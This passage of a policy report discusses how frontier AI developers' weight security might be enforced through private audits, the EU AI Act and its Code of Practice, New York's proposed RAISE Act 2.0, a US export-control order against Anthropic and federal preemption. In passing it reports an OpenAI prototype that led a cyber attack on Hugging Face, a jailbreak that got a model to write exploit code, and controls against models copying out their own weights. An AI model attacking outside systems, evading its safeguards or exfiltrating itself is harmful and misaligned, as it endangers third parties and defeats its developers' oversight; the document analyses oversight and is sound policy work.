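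Private audit firms check company accounts against principles written by a private non-profit under the SEC's oversight. Ball estimates that the fees average under 0.10 per cent of a listed company's revenue, a figure he got largely by having OpenAI's Codex analyse SEC data. He wants similar private bodies to verify that AI developers keep their safety and security promises. A law might not be necessary, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed the check. Ball discloses that he is an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, and that he owns a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

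The comparison works well for precise promises. In the earlier example of the two-person rule, an auditor could find the 40 engineers' access by listing every account that can read the weights. A claim to be "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is much harder to audit. AI security has nothing as detailed as the accounting rules, so two competent auditors could reach different answers.

Ball doesn't want officials to write those rules yet. He thinks they would probably make security worse, and that advanced AI will soon change which standards are possible and desirable. He expects private verifiers to help develop standards as they work. Until then, an auditor might have to give a clean report to a developer that had kept its promises but promised very little.

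Legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then dropped them. CSIS reports that New York removed them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them. Both laws now call only for developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Ball thinks the removal was probably for the better, because the drafts didn't settle who would do the audits, what qualifications auditors would need or how they would stay financially independent. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to submit to audits, according to Capitol Releases.

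The industry's leaders accept audits in principle. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would be embarrassed but not penalised.

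### The European Union's security duty

The European Union already has a loose legal standard. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

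This duty applies whatever the developer has promised. If the developer in the example had never mentioned a two-person rule, the EU could still argue that letting 40 engineers copy the weights was inadequate security. The Act's preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers. Unlike SB 53, it mentions securing algorithms as well as weights.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, indicates what "adequate" might mean. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer must set a "security goal" naming the attackers that its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of the model's current and expected capabilities.

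The Code therefore doesn't expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services. A draft from March 2025 made RAND's security level 3 the minimum, but the final version dropped that requirement. A developer whose models do much of its AI research could hardly claim that it didn't expect foreign states to be interested, particularly if it had warned investors about state hackers, as Anthropic has. But the developer judges this first, and the EU would have to show that it was wrong, so European developers still partly set their own standards.

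The Code is firmer about controls. It calls for a register of the devices and places where weights are stored, encryption, strict limits on which people and programs can access the weights, background checks, and isolation of running models so they can't copy themselves out. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

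Unlike the American state laws, the Code also requires signatories to report thefts that have hurt nobody. They must send an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Code expressly counts it as a breach when a thief, or the model itself, copies out the weights.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duty applies whether or not a developer signs. A developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. One that doesn't sign has to demonstrate adequate security in some other way, and the Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

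Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds Meta, but by refusing, Meta left itself freer to argue about what "adequate" means, because a signatory would find it awkward to call a control unreasonable after agreeing to it.

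### Whether the Act covers internal research

The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to its preamble, the duties also shouldn't apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that kept its best research system to itself would rely on this passage.

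But the same passage ends by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, and under the Code, signatories should protect a model throughout its life. On that reading, months of internal use before release would count as part of the model's life. The Commission could also argue that a system that writes the code for a company's commercial models is essential to the company's products.

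The Act might cover IM1, the OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. If IM1 came from the same main training run as a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the EU could treat it as a version of that model. But if OpenAI trained it separately and never meant to release it, the company could reasonably argue that the Act didn't apply. No court has decided the question.

For models that the Act does cover, the Code, unlike SB 53, recognises the danger by listing the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. However, automated research isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

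### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers to investigate and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents and information, and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The Act lets it appoint independent experts for an evaluation, so an outside check doesn't have to depend on an auditor the developer chose.

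If the Office finds a problem, it can require the developer to correct it or reduce the risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, so a developer that hides a weakness from the Office risks a fine for that too.

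Withdrawing a model from the European market is a severe commercial threat but a poor remedy for weak security in a laboratory. The developer can go on using the same weights for research in California, and a thief could still steal them. An order to correct the security would be more useful, and the threat of withdrawal might persuade a developer to obey it.

### What the AI Office has done since August

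Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, noted that the new powers were arriving days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The AI Office had an obvious first case to investigate. But it had already described "technical compliance dialogues", in effect private discussions with developers about their practices, as its preferred first tool. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office said these dialogues would continue after 2 August and might intensify, and that it could use its formal powers if they didn't resolve its concerns.

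No fine, recall or formal order against a frontier developer appears to have become public by early December. The Office may still have been active, since four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and discussions about a developer's security flaws ought to be private. Private discussions may also get flaws fixed faster than a legal fight would. But other developers can't learn from them what the Office considers adequate, and the public can't tell whether the Office has been too lenient.

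Staffing may also explain the caution. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the enforcement date for these models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. While the package was still a proposal, Lawfare noted that the delay didn't directly affect the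 Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0

A New York bill would apply more directly to internal research. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October 2026. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). That would include start-ups without revenue, which the existing RAISE Act largely exempts.

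Press reports describe these requirements:

- Every quarter, a developer would report how much of its AI research is automated, whether its models are speeding up work on later ones, and what computing resources it uses.
- It would notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- It would carry out a risk assessment every 90 days.
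- Independent examiners with a state licence would evaluate its safety practices and risk assessments, with an outside audit every year.
- A senior officer would certify its filings.

BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* gives the interval for risk assessments, and PYMNTS describes the yearly audits and the officer's certification.

In the quarterly reports, developers would have to tell a government about their automated research, whether or not they think it is dangerous. The reports' value would depend on developers using a common measure. A regulator couldn't rank Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their own figures, because Anthropic counts the share of work that AI leads, while Google DeepMind has published the share of code changes that agents handle from start to finish.

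The 72-hour notice rule would be harder to apply to automation than to a break-in. AI came to lead much more of Anthropic's research between February and August, but the increase did not become "significant" on any obvious day, so a developer could miss the deadline in good faith. The rule would work better if regulators set a threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last report.

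Certification would make it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about a security failure. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. In the example, an officer who had to sign a statement about access to the weights would have a strong reason to ask the security team whether it was true. The officer would then have to either sign a false statement or get the 40 engineers' access removed.

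### Daily fines, computing limits and court orders

Fines under the bill could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The existing RAISE Act uses the same figures, but per violation rather than per day. A daily rate would settle how to count a lapse that lasts for weeks, and would increase the fine for each day the developer delayed fixing it.

StateScoop reports that the bill would let the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. DIGIT is the new state office that administers the existing Act. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

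For a developer in a race, losing computing power could hurt more than a fine. Taking it away would also let a regulator slow a system's growth until its security caught up. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at the advocacy group Encode AI, defended the provision to StateScoop, saying that without it developers could move faster than safety measures as AI takes over more of the research.

Courts might not let New York use the power fully. The leading developers are based in California and run data centres in many states, and a company told to switch off processors in Texas would argue that New York was regulating business beyond its borders. The US Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects conduct elsewhere. But that case concerned rules for pork sold in California, and a direct limit on research in another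 state, on a model nobody in New York can buy, would be harder to defend.

BKReader reports that the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November. It would have to pass both houses and get the governor's signature to become law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

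Two narrower New York bills from May 2026 each cover one part of the same idea. Gounardes's S10456 would require minimum standards for developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026), and the other bill would create a system of third-party verifiers.

Governor Kathy Hochul has launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and the centre will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Hochul said the stakes were too high to take companies at their word. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It cannot inspect weights on a company's own servers, so it can more easily tell whether a promise to protect them is weak than whether the company has broken it.

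### Whether there are enough examiners

Few people understand both frontier AI and the methods of state hackers, and developers can pay them more than a government or an audit firm can. Snyder cites the limited access and time given to the outside review of the Hugging Face attack as a reason to license examiners, but licensing people doesn't give them the expertise. The EU's Code allows for the shortage by letting a developer go ahead without a qualified outsider to evaluate a model if it can't find one after a genuine search.

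The shortage is less serious for checking the security of weights than for judging what a model might do. Security firms already check who can open sensitive files at banks and cloud providers, and much of that work applies to model weights. An ordinary auditor could find the 40 engineers. Deciding whether a model has doubled the pace of AI research takes much rarer knowledge, so a state could begin with the security checks while more people learned to do the rest.

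Ball expects AI to do much of the verifying, and doubts that anyone could do it without AI. That would ease the shortage, but the best model might belong to the company under examination or to its main rival. An examiner would want to know that the model's assessments weren't biased in its maker's favour.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

An examiner who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for it, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Ball lists industry capture of the verifiers among the ways his proposal could fail. He also worries that verifiers and established developers might lobby together for rules that keep newcomers out.

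Changing who chooses the auditor can make audits much more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

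Measuring smoke is simpler than judging a security system, but the incentives are much the same. New York could require developers to pay into a fund that the state uses to hire examiners. Licensing examiners wouldn't achieve this by itself, but it would let the state remove an examiner who had approved something false. A legal right of access would also matter, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator that writes a harsh report.

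### Standards that go out of date

A list of controls written into law can become obsolete within a year. It can also encourage companies to do only what the list requires, which Ball calls box-checking. The American retailer Target passed an audit against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and later that year hackers stole the details of about 40 million cards from it.

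Supporters of legal standards would let a regulator revise them. ARI argues this matters most in a federal law, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when everyone agrees it needs changing. The New York State Senate bill on verifiers requires the state office to update its rules, where necessary, to reflect changes in the market for verifiers and in the science of catastrophic risk.

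A regulator that can rewrite the rules quickly has a lot of power over the companies it regulates. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made this objection to the original RAISE bill, and it applies more strongly to version 2.0, under which officials could also limit a company's computing power. Notice and public comment before rules change, and a right to challenge new rules in court, would reduce the danger but slow the updates.

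The EU's Code avoids some of this difficulty by stating an objective, listing measures that achieve it and allowing substitutes. A regulator could also write into its rules the few controls that are unlikely to become outdated. Logging every access to the weights and requiring a second person's approval will probably still be sensible in five years, whatever new attacks appear. Defences against AI agents that find unknown software flaws will need to be revised much more often.

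### Security secrets in one place

An honest report on a developer's defences would also help an attacker get past them. A regulator that collected such reports from every frontier developer would become a target itself, and governments have had sensitive files stolen before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Spies would also have reason to become examiners, since an examiner might see inside several laboratories.

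Much of the sensitive material can stay with the developer. Examiners can inspect systems on the company's premises, as the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack did, and report a finding to the state without including a diagram of the network. From a finding such as "Forty people can copy the weights without approval", a regulator can see that a rule has been broken. The same finding would be of little use to a thief once the developer had fixed the problem, and the state could keep it confidential until then.

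However, the less evidence the state keeps, the harder it is to catch a careless or dishonest examiner. The developer could preserve the evidence under seal so that a second examiner can recheck it at random. Both examiners would need vetting, and the developer would still have to let outsiders see how it guards its most valuable files. Refusing the examiners entry would keep those details from two more people, but the 40 engineers could still copy the weights.

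## Federal control: export controls, testing before release and preemption of state law

Guarding secrets from foreign spies is already the federal government's job, and some people conclude that it should have sole charge of securing frontier models. Dean Ball doesn't want officials to write detailed security standards yet, but he thinks any law should be federal. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, he calls the development of these models "clearly interstate commerce". He argues that national-security risks from a very expensive, globally distributed technology are a federal responsibility if anything is. He adds that when the federal government takes over such a field, it usually displaces state law to avoid confusion about who is responsible.

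Model weight security is probably the best example for this view. RAND's top two security levels describe attacks by capable countries, and federal agencies know far more than a state attorney general about what those countries are attempting. A theft from a laboratory in San Francisco would also endanger people outside California. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

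The nuclear comparison is weaker support for *exclusive* federal control, because state courts can still punish carelessness in an industry whose safety rules are federal. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear plant safety didn't bar a $10 million punitive award under Oklahoma law over a worker's contamination with plutonium.

### How export controls reach model weights

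The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Sending a controlled file abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, known as a "deemed export", so the controls can apply to a researcher working in California.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described the rule as "a global licensing regime" for such models and for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal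 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

Even if the administration had enforced the rule, it would have been a clumsy response to weak security. Export law penalises a company for sending something abroad without a licence, but a developer hasn't sent its weights anywhere if a spy steals them. BIS can attach security conditions to a licence, but only when a developer needs one. In the earlier example, where any of 40 engineers, acting alone, can copy the weights, export law would matter mainly if some of them were foreign nationals.

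### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

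The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department sends these fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on one power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers items at risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

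The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

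Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details. It understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards.

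Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the exploit task, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

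Kessler, however, told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Since the department hasn't published its evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether it had found something worse than the jailbreak Anthropic describes.

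### Whether weak security was part of the ground

The government was worried about safeguards that stop customers from misusing a released model, so inadequate security was part of the reason only in a loose sense. The reported wording of the letter contains no accusation that Anthropic guarded its weights badly, let insiders abuse their access or failed to contain a model.

The jailbreak did not clearly amount to a security shortfall either. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them narrow or expensive to find. A narrow jailbreak is consistent with that statement. The department acted because it saw a danger, regardless of whether Anthropic had met its commitments, and it could do the same to a developer that had met all its own published standards.

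### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, and extended access to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick had considered "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

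Sobhan reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

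That last condition comes close to a severe penalty for breaking a security promise. Anthropic risks suddenly losing its best products, whereas a developer that breaks its framework in California risks a lawsuit and at most $1 million per violation. However, the promise to "proactively detect and address security risks" is very vague, and the official who imposed the controls would also decide whether Anthropic had broken it.

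### Doubts about the legal basis

Mayer Brown calls the department's claim of authority novel in two respects. Earlier export rules had treated weights or source code as the controlled item, but the letter appeared to cover the model itself. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

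These doubts matter less for theft, because someone who copies the weights abroad receives the file itself. An order about who may hold or handle the weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than one about who may chat with the model.

No court has settled the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, but the department's retreat may have left the judge with little to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the main federal statute on judicial review, so a challenger usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress also asked about the department's authority and described the order as a significant new use of export controls with implications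 well beyond one model.

### Early government access, and the argument that it is a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

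The order states that it doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order has produced one anyway. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider launch came after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved it. The centre thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

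In the administration's defence, a developer breaks no law by declining to take part. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said after talks with the White House that the order would apply only to models that are a step change in hacking ability, not to every new version. He also said that cutting the period to 30 days let developers take part without delaying a release.

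Kessler's testimony makes it hard to see compliance with the order as voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that any company departing from the order's path should by now realise that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of its models, S&P Global reported. A company that risks a worldwide shutdown by refusing has little choice. Still, developers have no application process, published criteria or decision they can appeal, all of which a true licensing law would provide.

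The administration completed the framework in August but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable. But she points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the tests.

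The order has two gaps for systems that speed up AI research. It defines covered models by their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking could escape review. It also counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so the period never starts if a developer keeps its best research system for internal use. The June letter did restrict internal use, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models at work.

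### Refusing to buy as a sanction

The government can also punish a developer by refusing to buy from it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far it can take this, although the dispute was not about weak security. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

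On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. He had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording that decided the cases:

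| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (a 2018 law for all agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
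| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users had asked for. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national-security threat.

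The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes but conflict on motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California decision without rejecting it. The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whereas the appeals court found that the department had acted over a contract term.

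Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

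If the ruling survives, agencies could use the same law against a developer with poor security. The statute covers a risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, which would include a spy who alters the weights of a poorly guarded model. That seems a more natural use of the law than the one the court approved. The law fits theft less well, because it requires a threat to the products that the government uses or to the information on them, and a thief who runs a copy of the model in another country does not affect the agency's own copy.

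The financial effect may also be smaller than the label suggests. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. The greater pressure may come through other contractors. National Law Review warns that some may drop Anthropic's products entirely because it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool used in a contractor's accounting department.

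### The draft Great American AI Act

Congress could give federal control a firmer legal basis. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors cited the need for uniform rules as one of their reasons, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

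The draft borrows much of its content from the state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow them, and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. They would also have to submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A developer that failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions, while SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for injunctions. The commerce secretary could also make rules setting minimum quality standards.

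"Independent verification organizations" would carry out the audits. Trahan has described them as accredited private bodies that would work inside the laboratories, assess their safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. An examiner working inside a developer could also check a system it never intends to release.

In exchange, the draft would block state laws related to AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that Trahan had already met significant opposition over this part. The block makes the most sense for a company that would otherwise have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois by different deadlines. But the federal system would need new rules and accredited verifiers before it could work. If the block took effect first, nobody would hold developers accountable for following their frameworks until that system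 was ready.

### What preemption would leave of state law

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 are the state laws most exposed to preemption, because they regulate how developers manage risks while building and testing models. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would be similarly exposed. Preemption would not affect federal law on false statements, so the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department could continue to enforce it.

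It is harder to tell whether preemption would block California's case against OpenAI. The case rests on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't mention AI but which the state is applying to the way OpenAI tests its models. A federal bar limited to state statutes written for AI would not affect the case, but a bar on any state law "as applied to" AI development could stop much of it.

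Supreme Court decisions on other products suggest that federal law might block California's complaint about unsafe testing but not its deception claim. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers could sue under Maine's law against deceptive practices even though federal law barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, because the duty not to deceive applies to every business. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal approval of a heart catheter prevented a patient from suing under state law over the catheter's design. California's deception claim resembles the smokers' case, while its complaint about unsafe testing is closer to the patient's, particularly if a federal verifier had approved the tests.

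In a law preempting state law, Congress can also end pending cases if it says so, as it did in 2005 for many lawsuits against gun makers. If Congress didn't, California would argue that the new law doesn't excuse conduct from July 2026. That argument would help the state collect penalties for the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would help less with an injunction, which governs what OpenAI does next.

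### The executive branch, the states and the November elections

The White House has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also led to the FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy.

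An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, and no federal statute yet governs how developers secure frontier models. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork rules also made it harder to challenge a state law for burdening interstate commerce. The order may have a more immediate effect on state legislators, who have to consider whether a new AI bill could cost their state money.

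In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban came with no federal safety rules, which is why the Great American AI Act pairs its shorter ban with audits and penalties.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so supporters of preemption will have to start again, with Democratic leaders deciding what reaches a vote. A bill that bars state laws but imposes only weak federal duties now looks unlikely to pass. A stronger version of the Obernolte–Trahan bargain has better prospects, but it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

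The new majority's committee chairs can subpoena officials and documents without the president's signature. The Center for American Progress had already urged the next Congress to hold hearings on the secret framework if the current one would not. The first result of the elections may therefore be that the public learns the government's criteria.

### Using these powers against a real security shortfall

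No other instrument has worked as quickly as the June letter. It took two models off the market within hours, whereas California took four months to file a complaint against OpenAI and may need years to win. The government couldn't wait for a trial if it learned that a foreign intelligence service was about to copy a model's weights.

But the letter would have been poorly suited to the developer whose 40 engineers can each copy the weights without a second person's approval. A licence requirement would cut off the foreign nationals among them and leave the Americans' access unchanged. It would be useful mainly as a threat. Anthropic added a safeguard within 19 days to get its models back, and this developer would probably restore two-person approval even faster.

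But officials can use the same threat to get something unrelated to security. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, calls the June order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Just Security notes that nobody explained why the department had singled out Anthropic, a company already fighting the Pentagon in court. Nothing in the public record proves that the department acted out of spite, and Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the risk of foreign misuse. Because the evaluation is unpublished, though, the department can't easily show that it would have treated another developer the same way.

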